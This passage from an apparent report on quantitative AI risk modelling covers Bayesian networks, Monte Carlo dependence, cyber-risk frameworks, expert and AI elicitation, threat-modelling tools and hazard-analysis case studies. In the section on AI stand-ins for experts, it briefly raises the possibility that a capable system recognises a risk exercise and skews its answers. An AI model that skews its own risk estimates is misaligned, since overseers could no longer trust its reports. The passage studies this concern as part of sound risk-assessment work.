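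However, each yes-or-no influence added to a node doubles the rows of probabilities it needs, so a node with three needs eight rows and one with ten needs 1,024. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues lists this growth among the method's limitations, along with the fact that a standard network cannot contain a loop. The ward may well have a loop, in which a missed infection leads the hospital to lower the alarm threshold, more false alarms follow, and staff who tire of them miss another infection.

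### Monte Carlo simulation and the problem of dependence

So far every input has been a single number, but the analyst is unsure of all of them. In the St Louis test, the score detected 15 of 21 infections at its better threshold. A Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1, can express how uncertain the true detection rate remains after those 21 cases. An analyst who starts with no preference for any value would conclude that the rate is probably between 50% and 86%, with about a 3% chance that it is below 50%, the invented ward's break-even point. If a tenth of infections also had stale data, the AI model would have to detect 56% of the others to break even, and would have about an 8% chance of falling short. Both chances of falling short are optimistic, because the researchers fitted the threshold to the hospital's own data.

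When several inputs are uncertain, there is rarely a simple formula for the resulting probabilities, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each input from its distribution, calculates the missed share, and repeats this thousands of times. If 12% of the runs give a missed share above 30%, the analyst reports a 12% chance that the tool makes things worse.

The estimated risk depends on whether the computer draws the inputs separately or together. Suppose two inputs each have a 10% chance of being much worse than expected. Both go wrong in 1% of draws if they are independent, but in as many as 10% if a single cause drives both. Separate draws therefore tend to understate the chance of a very bad outcome when inputs share a cause.

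A set of *n* inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be dependent, so five inputs have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues write in their workshop paper that most current AI risk models assume independence, which they consider rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Touzet and colleagues also find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect dependencies.

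Estimating all 45 correlations is seldom realistic, and each estimate adds uncertainty. Analysts can replace several correlations with a common cause, such as ward staffing. Where they cannot identify a cause, they can use a copula, a function that makes variables move together without changing their individual distributions. Often the easiest solution is to build a risk model with fewer inputs.

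### Three frameworks for general-purpose AI

Three research groups have built these calculations into frameworks intended mainly for general-purpose AI, particularly its possible contribution to large-scale harms such as cyberattacks.

The scenario method of Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, has six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, select indicators of what an AI model can do, estimate how those abilities change each part, and combine the results by Monte Carlo simulation. For cyberattacks, the parts multiply:

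annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups each attempt five attacks a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the total would be $30 million. Separating the number of attempts from the success rate shows that most of this increase comes from the extra attempts, which a test of hacking skill would not measure.

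Experts estimate how an AI model's ability affects risk. They take a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and assume it is the hardest one the AI model can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, the probability that a criminal group using that AI model could develop a certain kind of malware. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating test score to probability. The final output is a probability distribution of annual harm, which supports statements such as "an X% chance of more than $Y in damage".

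Murray and colleagues acknowledge their simplifications. Their gates have no "leak" term, the usual allowance for unmodelled causes, which in effect gives Kaplan and Garrick's residual category of unlisted scenarios zero probability. The method also ignores that easier attacks will probably attract more attackers, and it probably understates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network for judging whether an AI system has crossed a threshold that society should not tolerate. AI companies already publish such thresholds, but many rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant" and treat the threshold as a yes-or-no cut-off. The network would instead give a probability for each state of a threshold, for example "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable", and update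 those probabilities as evidence arrives.

The paper illustrates this with phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to steal information. Its network links the AI system's command of language and the strength of email filters, among other things, to whether an employee opens a malicious email. Evidence for such nodes includes an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, in which 54% of recipients clicked on messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for traditional attacks. In the same study, an AI model used as a detector caught 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms. Multiplying the 3% that escape by 54% suggests that fewer than 2% of messages would succeed. But this assumes that a message's chance of fooling people is independent of its chance of escaping the filter, which is the same error as assuming that clinicians' vigilance is independent of the tool.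 If wording that fools people is also more likely to get past the filter, the true figure would be higher.

The phishing network is only an illustration. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into the probabilities such a network needs.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes a banded method that prioritises breadth. Assessors work through a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. They trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then give each scenario one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a likelihood band instead of an exact probability. The outputs are a report card of combined risk levels, a matrix that counts scenarios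 by severity and likelihood, and a log of the assumptions behind each rating.

In one of their examples, a hospital's AI system makes slightly biased diagnoses, and the small harms accumulate as it diagnoses more patients. Other hospitals adopt similar systems, so the same group of patients fares badly at all of them. Medical practice then adapts to the tools, which makes the bias harder to reverse. A risk model of a single ward would miss most of this pathway.

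### What carries over to a hospital or a factory

Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks and make no claim that it works for bias or effects on employment. A ward alarm also involves no attackers. But the method's structure still applies if the number of infections replaces the number of attacks, the share of infections the alarm misses replaces the chance of success, and the harm from each missed infection replaces the damage.

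Applied to the sepsis alarm, the three methods would produce quite different statements. These examples are invented:

| Method | Possible output | What the hospital must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Six-step scenarios | A 12% chance that the ward misses more infections with the tool than without it | An estimate of how much clinicians rely on the tool |
| Threshold network | 80% "acceptable", 15% "needs review", 5% "intolerable" | Definitions of the three states |
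| Banded pathways | Death after a silent alarm: between 1 and 10 per 1,000 infections | Agreement on what each severity level covers |

In some respects the hospital has an easier task than an analyst of catastrophic risk. Infections are common enough to count, and the hospital can measure how many its clinicians miss before it installs an alarm. After a ward has used the alarm for five years, though, nobody there will know how many infections its clinicians would now miss without it. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop paper that analysts will lose their baseline in a similar way, because attacks made without AI will become harder to identify as AI spreads.

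The question put to experts about benchmark tasks also has a useful equivalent for clinicians: "If the tool detected 70% of infections, how many of the others would you miss? What if it detected 90%?" Clinicians may trust a more accurate tool more, and a risk model that keeps reliance fixed as accuracy improves would leave this out. At 70% detection, the ward does worse than it did without the tool if clinicians miss more than 77% of the infections the tool doesn't flag.

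### Asking experts

When records are missing, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people who know the subject. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons and revise their answers in private, and the organisers combine the results. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence.

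Analysts have to judge how finely to divide the questions they ask experts. Small steps are easier to think about, but experts may picture different mechanisms for each one, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. A single broad question avoids this problem, but the answer doesn't show the reasoning behind it.

Building one risk model this way can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question. The companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), had nine such experts, who covered one scenario.

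There is little direct evidence that the resulting probabilities are accurate. In one check, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch planted errors, but the check involved only one expert and does not show that the other nine estimates were accurate.

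A hospital can use data to correct its experts' estimates. The threshold paper by Jackson and colleagues describes how to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from imaginary cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose a senior nurse estimates that clinicians miss half of the infections without an alert, and the analyst counts this as 5 out of 10. The ward then reviews ten such infections and finds that clinicians missed eight. The updated estimate is 13 out of 20, or 65%, which raises the overall missed share to just over 30%. At that level the tool has no expected benefit, but ten cases are few, and another ten could restore it.

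### AI models as stand-ins for experts

Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also use an AI model to stand in for them. They give it five detailed expert profiles, including one of a specialist in simulated attacks, and it produces an estimate and a rationale for each. They then average the five estimates.

Estimated risk rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks and moved in sensible directions when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences. Paired estimates from two benchmarks that measure similar abilities were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. The comparison with people was less reassuring, because the simulated experts agreed closely with only one of two human groups. The human groups also differed from each other, so it is hard to say what agreement with either would prove.

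Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy here. Five profiles given to one AI model share the same training data, so averaging their estimates does not cancel out errors as averaging five independent opinions might. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues also notes a circularity, since the system estimating the risk is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. If AI models underrate what AI models can do, the estimates will reflect that mistake. A very capable system might even recognise the exercise and skew its answers. Barrett and colleagues have a human expert check all the simulated estimates for implausible values, which would catch an absurd number more easily than a small, consistent bias.

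On a ward, an AI model could summarise published studies of alarm fatigue and suggest a starting probability range. But it would have no data on how often probes slip in that building, which a nurse could collect in a week with a tally sheet.

### When separate teams quantify the same plant

Industrial safety provides a more direct test of whether such numbers depend on who produces them. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the ASSURANCE project, in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage facility. The teams gave very different frequencies for the same accident scenarios, but those that used probabilistic methods largely agreed on how the scenarios ranked. Teams that ranked scenarios by their consequences alone could reach completely different conclusions.

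An ammonia store is a favourable case because its tanks, pipes and valves are familiar equipment. Teams analysing a new AI tool would have less evidence to draw on and might disagree about the ranking as well as the frequencies. The ammonia teams' agreement on the ranking could also reflect shared training and reference data. Still, the project gives some reason to trust a probabilistic ranking more than the frequencies used to produce it.

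### Finding the inputs that matter

Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain inputs could change a decision. In its simplest form, the analyst varies one input across its plausible range and holds the others fixed. For the ward with 10% stale data, where the missed share is 24.8%, the results are:

| Input | Plausible range | Missed share |
|---|---|---|
| Cases missed without an alert | 30% to 70% | 17.4% to 32.2% |
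| AI model's detection rate on good data | 60% to 80% | 28.4% to 21.2% |
| Cases missed despite an alert | 5% to 15% | 21.7% to 28.0% |
| Infections with stale data | 0% to 20% | 22.0% to 27.6% |

Only the first input can push the missed share above the original 30%, so before paying for another accuracy study, the hospital should find out how clinicians behave when the alarm is silent. A rough estimate is enough for any input that barely affects the result.

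Varying one input at a time can hide the effect of inputs changing together. If clinicians missed 70% of cases without an alert and data were stale in 20% of infections, the ward would miss 36.4% of infections, a larger increase than the sum of the increases from each change alone.

It also does nothing about an error that affects several inputs together. Murray and colleagues give the example of tests that fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, which would lower every risk estimate that relies on those tests. Blood cultures could cause the same problem on the ward because they miss some infections. The hospital will overlook those infections when it calculates the tool's detection rate and the clinicians' record with and without the tool.

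### Rival risk models, and rankings that survive bad numbers

Suppose the hospital cannot afford another nurse and is considering three cheaper fixes. Repairing the data feed would prevent 28 missed infections per 1,000. Staff training would prevent 37 if it cut the share of infections missed when there is no alert from 50% to 40%. Retraining the AI model to detect 75% of infections on good data, up from 70%, would prevent 18.

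None of these figures is very reliable, but their order is fairly stable. If the true share missed without an alert were anywhere from 40% to 60%, the ward's overall missed share could range from 21% to 29%, but staff training would still come first, the data feed second and retraining third.

A stronger test is to change the structure of the risk model. In a rival version, the problem is alarm fatigue rather than reliance. Clinicians have stopped responding to alerts and miss 30% of infections whether or not an alert sounds. Repairing the feed or retraining the AI model would achieve nothing, because nobody would act on the extra alerts. Training that cut the share of infections missed without an alert by ten percentage points would still prevent 37 cases per 1,000. The hospital can therefore choose training without knowing which version is right, but it should check whether staff still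 respond to alerts before spending money on the feed.

In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues recommend that analysts maintain several risk models for this reason. Two models may produce very different estimates of annual damage but still rank the same intervention as best. Weather forecasters also average competing forecasts, giving more weight to those with better records. AI analysts mostly lack such records, so for now they learn more from looking at where their risk models differ than from averaging the results. Similar results are also weak evidence if the models leave out the same factors.

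Rankings are not enough when a decision depends on whether risk is below a limit. US aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite as a precedent, require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets such a limit requires an upper bound on the risk. But every AI risk model covers only some of the possible scenarios, and participants in the workshop suggested that many current methods in effect give lower bounds.

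Wisakanto and colleagues use bands partly to avoid false precision. Bands suit risks that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. They are too coarse for the ward, because missed shares of 22% and 32% would probably fall into the same band, even though the tool helps at 22% and does harm at 32%. A range such as "21% to 29%, mainly because we do not know how much clinicians rely on the alarm" would be more useful, and would also show the hospital what to measure.

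Another advantage of numbers over words is that they are easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage does not rise, the analysts know they have to revise the model, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. The ward's review of ten infections is a small example of such a revision. At the updated estimate of 65% missed without an alert, repairing the data feed narrowly replaces training as the best of the three remedies. The repair would also cut the overall missed share from just over 30% to 26.5%, and the tool would again do more good than harm.

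## Software tools that build and update risk models

So far, each revision of the ward's risk model has meant redrawing diagrams and redoing calculations by hand. Several research groups have built software that does part of this work. They call their tools "model-based", meaning that the tools work from a machine-readable description of the whole system, including its parts, the data that pass between them and the people involved. The software derives hazards or threats from this description, so updating the description also updates the analysis, whereas with a risk model kept as a text document, someone has to remember to check for new threats. If the hospital decides to send sepsis alarms to nurses' phones, for example, an engineer adds a phone to the description and the software lists the threats that come with it.

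### From a diagram to a list of threats

ThreatFinderAI is a tool for building threat models around assets, the data and functions that an attacker might steal or damage. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the tool on a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters for its customers.

The user first names the most important asset and the property to protect, in this case customer data and confidentiality. The user then draws the system in a diagram editor, using a library of 72 symbols for AI assets, each with a machine-readable label. The firm's diagram connected its customer database, a language model on another company's cloud and a commercial source of case files. The tool used the labels to extract ten assets and displayed the four relevant to confidentiality.

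The tool then looks up each asset in a knowledge graph, a database of linked entries, which draws on three public catalogues of attacks on AI. The graph links each attack to a type of asset and a stage in the AI system's life. For example, it links training data from an untrusted supplier to "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants misleading examples. For the firm's customer data, the tool proposed six threats. The user decides which apply, and the firm's architect removed those that arise only during model training. This left three threats: customer data could leak through the prompt, appear in a letter where it did not belong, or be stolen from the database. The firm already faced the threat of theft from the database, so the analysis continued with the other two. The tool used the same graph to suggest countermeasures, such as removing names from prompts and having a person review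 each letter.

The last step estimates the remaining risk. The tool matched the two threats to possible costs: a data protection fine, lost customers and a legal dispute over copyrighted text. For each, the user estimates a range for the number of events in ten years and for the cost per event, and gives a confidence level. The tool models the cost per event with a log-normal distribution, which allows for a few very large losses, and the number of events with a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for event counts. It then combines the two in a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 runs.

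The results look too high for the estimates behind them. The firm expected at most five episodes of lost customers, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs. Five episodes at the midpoint of that range would cost 1.5 million francs, but the tool's middle estimate was 1.8 million. The paper calls the results annual, which would widen the gap. The tool also takes separate estimates for the fine and the lost customers, although a single leak could cause both. Von der Assen and colleagues accept that nobody can check such figures while data on AI risks are so scarce, and value the figures mainly as a way to start a discussion.

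### Seven beginners and 44 threats

To test ThreatFinderAI, von der Assen and colleagues used a platform that collects clinical data and trains AI models on them. Four experts in security and data science built a threat model of the platform without the tool and listed 44 threats. Seven people with no background in cybersecurity then watched a video tutorial and modelled the same platform with the tool. Two had degrees in data science and three in software or information systems; the others were a pharmacist and a lawyer. The experts assessed the seven participants' work.

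Four of the seven participants (both data scientists, one of the software graduates and the pharmacist) found every relevant threat. The paper gives no scores for the other three, although its summary states that "participants effectively identified all potential threats". The participants rated the tool's usability at 62 out of 100 on average, and the lawyer gave the lowest rating, 45.

The experiment tested recognition more than discovery, because the tool's library of 96 threats included all 44 on the experts' list and nobody had to think of a threat unprompted. A participant who accepted every entry would have identified all 44, along with 52 that the experts had not listed. The paper reports that users still had to discard less relevant suggestions, but not how many they wrongly kept. The experiment also had no comparison group working from a printed copy of the catalogues. It shows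 that some beginners can retrieve known threats with the tool, which is useful to an organisation with no security staff, but it does not show that the tool finds threats that experts overlook.

### Linking components, hazards, requirements and tests

Engineers who design cars or aircraft often already have a machine-readable description of their design in the Systems Modeling Language (SysML), a standard notation for a system's parts, behaviour, requirements and tests, and the links between them. Nolte and Maurer (2025) adapt SysML to automated driving in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*. They begin with an ontology, a formal list of concepts and their relations. It records, for example, that a pedestrian is a traffic participant and that a scenario is a sequence of scenes. They turn these concepts into SysML labels, so that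 a diagram can show a "pedestrian" where standard SysML would show a generic "block".

In their example, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian, hidden between two of them, is about to step into the road. One diagram names the situation and those involved, another breaks the scene down into lanes, markings and vehicles, and a third sets out the order in which the car must respond to them. The safety analysis refers to these same elements. A chain of links in this style could run as follows:

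camera → car detects the pedestrian too late → car must pass parked vehicles slowly enough to stop → track test with a dummy stepping out

If engineers replace the camera, they can follow the links to every hazard, requirement and test they need to revisit. They can also trace a failed track test back to the hazard that is no longer under control. For the sepsis alarm, the links would run from the oxygen probe to the silent alarm, then to the "no score" requirement, and then to the test of unplugging a probe.

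Nolte and Maurer say that such methods help keep an analysis consistent but cannot ensure it is complete, because nobody can foresee every traffic scenario. They work through an example but do not test the method with practising engineers, and they concede that drawing the diagrams is tedious.

Even a consistency check works only if someone has recorded how the model's values are related. *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (Gower, Henshaw and Ji, 2026) examines a public SysML description of Apollo 11. The description requires at least 34.5 meganewtons of thrust at lift-off but specifies five engines of 6.77 meganewtons each, for a total of 33.85. The shortfall isn't flagged because the description doesn't include a calculation of the total.

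SysML also has no built-in way to mark a value or an event as uncertain. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (Zhang, Li and Yue, 2026) adds labels that do this. In its cruise-control example, one label marks the radar as a source of uncertainty because something may block it. The description then has two branches. If the radar is clear, the controller receives its signal and brakes or accelerates accordingly. If the radar is blocked, the controller keeps waiting, and another label marks a high risk of collision. Other labels record whether the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and whether engineers could reduce it.

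An analyst could describe the sepsis alarm's blank screen in the same way, with one branch for a low score and another for missing data. The notation can include probabilities, but the radar example gives none, so it shows where the uncertainty lies but not how much it matters. Zhang and colleagues applied the labels to seven published cases, which shows that the notation is expressive. They say evidence is still needed that it helps trace uncertainty through a system.

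### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

A language model can draft STPA's long lists of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios in minutes. However, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found ChatGPT unreliable without human intervention when they tried it on an emergency brake and an electricity management system. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM on their own, and both showed weaknesses.

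Three more recent studies give detailed counts. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*). Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used four language models to look for new failures in the Radiation Planning Assistant, an AI system that plans radiotherapy (*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*). Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on hazard analyses from the car industry (*SAFARI*).

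| Study | Language models produced | Who judged | Result | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | 50 unsafe control actions | Annotators familiar with STPA | 39 useful, 6 correct but useless, 5 incorrect | Not measured |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | 50 loss scenarios | The same annotators | 49 useful, 1 correct but useless | Not measured |
| Nair and colleagues | 190 possible failures | Physicists, engineers and software developers | 79 new, 67 duplicates, 44 irrelevant or meaningless | Not measured |
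| Wu and colleagues | Risk classes for 1,000 test cases | Comparison with safety engineers' ratings | At best 53% correct | 15% to 41% of cases that needed a safety class received none |

The count of 49 useful loss scenarios out of 50 overstates GPT-4o's performance. The researchers' prompt included hazards from other systems in the same textbook, and 22 of the scenarios concerned those hazards. One described a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The annotators rated all 22 correct and useful for an analysis of aircraft brakes. Excluding them, at most 27 of the 50 were useful. The textbook is also public, so GPT-4o may have seen the brake example in training.

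The radiotherapy study was a harder test, because experts had already analysed the planning system twice and listed 290 possible failures in the second analysis alone. The three most serious new failures were that staff skip a check because they assume the software has done it, that they leave responsibility to one another, and that nobody is assigned to check the outlines the AI system draws on a scan. The first resembles a failure on the earlier list, though Nair and colleagues argue that the cause is different. Two groups of users in South Africa found the risks plausible but said that their physicists and oncologists already check every plan.

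The language models were worse at rating how much each failure mattered. Their risk priority numbers averaged 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mainly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect.

Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness when language models assessed hazards in cars. Engineers rate how severe a hazardous event would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it, and a fixed table converts these ratings into a safety class. In every case, the car accelerated or pulled unintentionally. The language models usually identified who was at risk, but their accounts of how the accident would happen scored at most 0.20 out of 1 for agreement with the experts' accounts, often because they left out a slope or the distance to the car in front. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already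 slowing down. Experts thought the driver could easily avoid a collision, but the language model rated the situation as very hard to control and assigned the strictest class.

The more dangerous error is to give no safety class to a case that needs one. The models did this in 15% of such cases, and in 41% when the researchers asked them to write out their reasoning first. Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates may be out of date. Measuring what newer models miss requires a study that, like this one, starts from an independent list of hazards.

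Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that people reviewing an AI-generated hazard list spend most of their effort checking the listed hazards and too little looking for others. He recommends that analysts write their own list first and then ask the AI to find gaps. The argument is theoretical and draws on studies of automation in other fields, but the remedy takes little extra work.

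### What the library and the diagram leave out

A tool that relies on a fixed library cannot propose a threat that the library lacks. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested Microsoft's threat modelling tool on a practice banking application with 63 known flaws. The tool covered 35 flaws but none of the ten in the application's AI customer service feature. The researchers' own tool, which combines catalogues of AI attacks with a language model, covered 58, including all ten. The test did not count irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed every possible threat would also have scored well. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared six tools based on language models with human analysts and found the tools particularly weak on the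 threats that experts identify.

The analysis can cover only the controllers and actions included in the diagram. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates a slot for every listed control action and every way it could be unsafe. The language model must fill each slot or mark it as not applicable, so no listed action can be skipped. But the language model also lists the controllers, and if it omits the night nurse, the tool creates no slots for the nurse's actions.

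The library and the diagram seldom show how people in a workplace actually work. The library may well include faulty sensors, but it will not include the fact that one nurse on this ward covers twice the usual number of infants at night. The law firm's analysis has a similar gap. The firm gave less weight to errors in the letters because an advisor would check each one, but a busy advisor may only skim them after a few hundred good letters. The radiotherapy study comes closest to closing this gap. Language models suggested general problems with responsibility, and then hospital staff described who checks what, which required people who worked there.

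### Keeping a risk model current

A deployed system's risk model goes out of date when engineers change the system, researchers discover new threats, or staff change how they work.

If engineers maintain one system description for both design and safety, software can use the links in it to trace what a design change affects. When someone changes an element, the software should mark everything that depends on that element as suspect until a person reviews it. For instance, if the hospital retrains its sepsis model, the 70% detection rate and every estimate calculated from it need review. Gower and colleagues call this marking the first extension their framework needs.

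Threat catalogues have to be updated as new threats appear. *SMSI* (2026) describes a tool that matches the parts in a SysML system description to a public database of software vulnerabilities. The tool consulted the database only once, so it misses vulnerabilities published later, and it can fail to match parts with vague descriptions. A hospital using it would have to repeat the search regularly and name its components precisely.

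Changes in working practice are the hardest to capture because staff can alter their habits without anyone editing a diagram. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a shared database of failures, to which users can submit new ones through a portal. With a similar portal, a nurse on the newborn ward could report that colleagues have started to silence the loose-probe signal at night. Professionals who tried the radiotherapy toolkit found it usable, but its developers have not yet evaluated its effect on risk analysis. Putting expiry dates on estimates would also help. In the cruise-control example, Zhang and colleagues attach a duration of 30 days to one statement of belief, and a hospital could do the same for its estimate of how much clinicians rely on the alarm.

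Language models could propose updates from reports and logs, but someone would have to check them. Gower and colleagues asked three language models why the Apollo designers made particular choices. Under deadline pressure, nine of fifteen answers contained claims that the system description did not support, all of them historically plausible. When the researchers added records of where values came from and how settled they were, and told the models to respect them, only one of 45 answers was unsupported. Deadline pressure still caused failures, though about half as many as before. Gower and colleagues therefore propose quarantining every AI contribution until a named reviewer approves it, but they have not yet tested this rule. Tetteh and colleagues add a log of the language model and the version of the system description used for each analysis, so that later readers can tell whether either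 has changed.

Automatic updating works best for quantities that software already records. The alarm system could count stale oxygen readings every night and correct that input without help. But in the ward's sensitivity analysis, the input that mattered most was the share of infections that clinicians miss when no alarm sounds. No log contains that share, so someone has to read the infected infants' records and work out when a doctor first suspected sepsis.

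## Case studies of AI in medicine, welfare and industry

Most of the ward figures used so far are invented, but analysts have applied hazard analysis to real AI systems, some in use and some still experimental. Their case studies differ in how much of each system the analysts could examine, and none of those below compares its findings with harm in operation.

### What practitioners wanted to see

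In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners about FMEA and STPA. The practitioners assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six technology companies. Four of the companies had formal ethics reviews, but interviewees said that companies rewarded product teams for launching products and that reviewers often lacked the power to make those teams fix problems. One research scientist had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which STPA requires.

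The interviewer introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with a new surgical technique, spending about five minutes on each, so the answers are first impressions. Participants liked that STPA starts from losses. They were less sure that either method could handle a system with no fixed purpose, such as a large language model. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might have to hire a new type of person. Participants were interested in exploring STPA only if they saw concrete evidence of how it worked and what it delivered.

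A case study shows whether analysts can finish the work with the time and access they have. It may also reveal a kind of hazard that nobody had listed, or show that outsiders know things the developers do not. It cannot show that the list of hazards is complete, because there is usually no independent list to compare it with. It also cannot show that the scenarios are accurate until someone looks for them in operation. A second team would have to analyse the same system with a simpler method to find out whether the original method was worth the effort.

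### An insulin pump and an image generator

Besides the sepsis alarm, the PHASE guideline drew on the experimental insulin pump and the image generators. The pump's AI model uses reinforcement learning, or reward-based trial and error, as does the emergency brake in the DeepSTPA study. The model is meant to fit the dose to the individual, because clinical trials often leave out people with several illnesses and people from minority groups, so the standard dose may suit them less well.

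For this case, the lead author worked with two reinforcement learning researchers for seven or eight months. One of the researchers was developing dosing algorithms and knew the clinical setting through work with physicians. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for the analysis. Within the boundary around the device, they found 17 unsafe control actions, such as the AI model setting too large a dose or the pump delivering it late. They traced these to seven causes, including a badly designed reward, a damaged tube and a glucose monitor that takes readings at the wrong rate. None of the 17 involved a social or ethical harm.

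Such harms appeared when the analysis extended beyond the device; an analysis of the device alone would have found only mechanical dangers. The analysis of how developers design the AI model included a scenario in which the simulated patients used for training are too similar, so the pump learns doses that work poorly for under-represented groups. In the analysis of patient care, a doctor might prescribe the pump to someone unsuited to it, or withhold it from someone who would benefit.

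The device diagram also shows no way for patients to enter information into the pump. A patient might have asked what to do when they feel ill and the monitor reads normal, but the team of three included no patients. The pump was still at the research stage, so there was no record of use to check the findings against.

The image-generator case drew on more people, with eight interviews and a workshop of 15 participants, among them developers and artists. But it did not examine a specific product. The researchers pieced together a typical platform from the interviews and from published documents, and assumed that it had one filter for prompts and another for finished images. They found 47 unsafe control actions:

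| Boundary | Unsafe control actions | Example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | The ethics team sends its filtering requirements too late, so the product team uses outdated filters |
| Combining the AI model with its filters | 16 | The ethics team does not update a filter threshold, so one tuned for a different purpose stays in use |
| Making a storyboard for a client | 9 | The filmmaker cannot find a prompt that produces what the client asked for |

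After gathering the information, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on the analysis for each boundary. That is a modest amount of time for a company, and it partly answers the practitioners' question about feasibility.

As far as the researchers knew, they were the first to identify the hazard that filters built around English words could influence how language changes. Nobody has shown that this happens. The researchers checked their results against published research and with experts, which is a reasonable way to catch implausible entries but is least useful for a new hazard, because the literature doesn't cover it.

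### A welfare tool seen from outside

Caseworkers in a Dutch city use a tool called Avola to help decide whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies explicit rules that its designers derived from the law and legal experts have checked, and it contains no trained AI model. It serves as decision support, and a caseworker makes the formal decision. The city rates Avola as high-risk in its public algorithm register, which describes 18 systems in use.

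In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) recruited eight people to find out what the register leaves out. Four worked for the city, two for municipal ombudsmen (who mediate between residents and the city) and two for civil society organisations. Six of them took part in three-hour workshops, where each added whatever they thought was missing to a large printed map of the system. The researchers merged the six maps and carried out the STPA themselves. They could also read the city's unpublished assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. No caseworkers, claimants or developers took part.

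City staff added the aldermen, who rely on risk assessments when they approve or reject a tool. Civil society staff added routes for complaints and asked whether the assessments covered the version of the software in use. The ombudsmen's staff added the least, partly because they found the exercise foreign to their work. One of them said that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. But the same person also suggested that the government records Avola consults might be out of date, which became the starting point for the first loss scenario.

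In that scenario, Avola applies the law correctly to old information and recommends refusing a claim. The caseworker, who thinks the tool simply implements the law, does not look for an error. The slipped oxygen probe on the newborn ward also led to a correct calculation on stale data. A civil society participant suggested that working conditions could make this worse, because caseworkers are short of time and may have to justify in writing any departure from Avola's advice. If the claimant complains, the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. Because the city keeps no error figures, it might treat each complaint as a single case and never ask the supplier to correct a repeated fault.

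The unpublished assessment showed that error figures were missing. When asked which measures of error the city used, its staff had answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Nobody can know that errors are marginal without counting them. The public could not have seen this answer in the register, which states only that the assessment took place. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence of fundamental rights violations in the document, and they acknowledge that the supplier may test Avola more rigorously than the document records.

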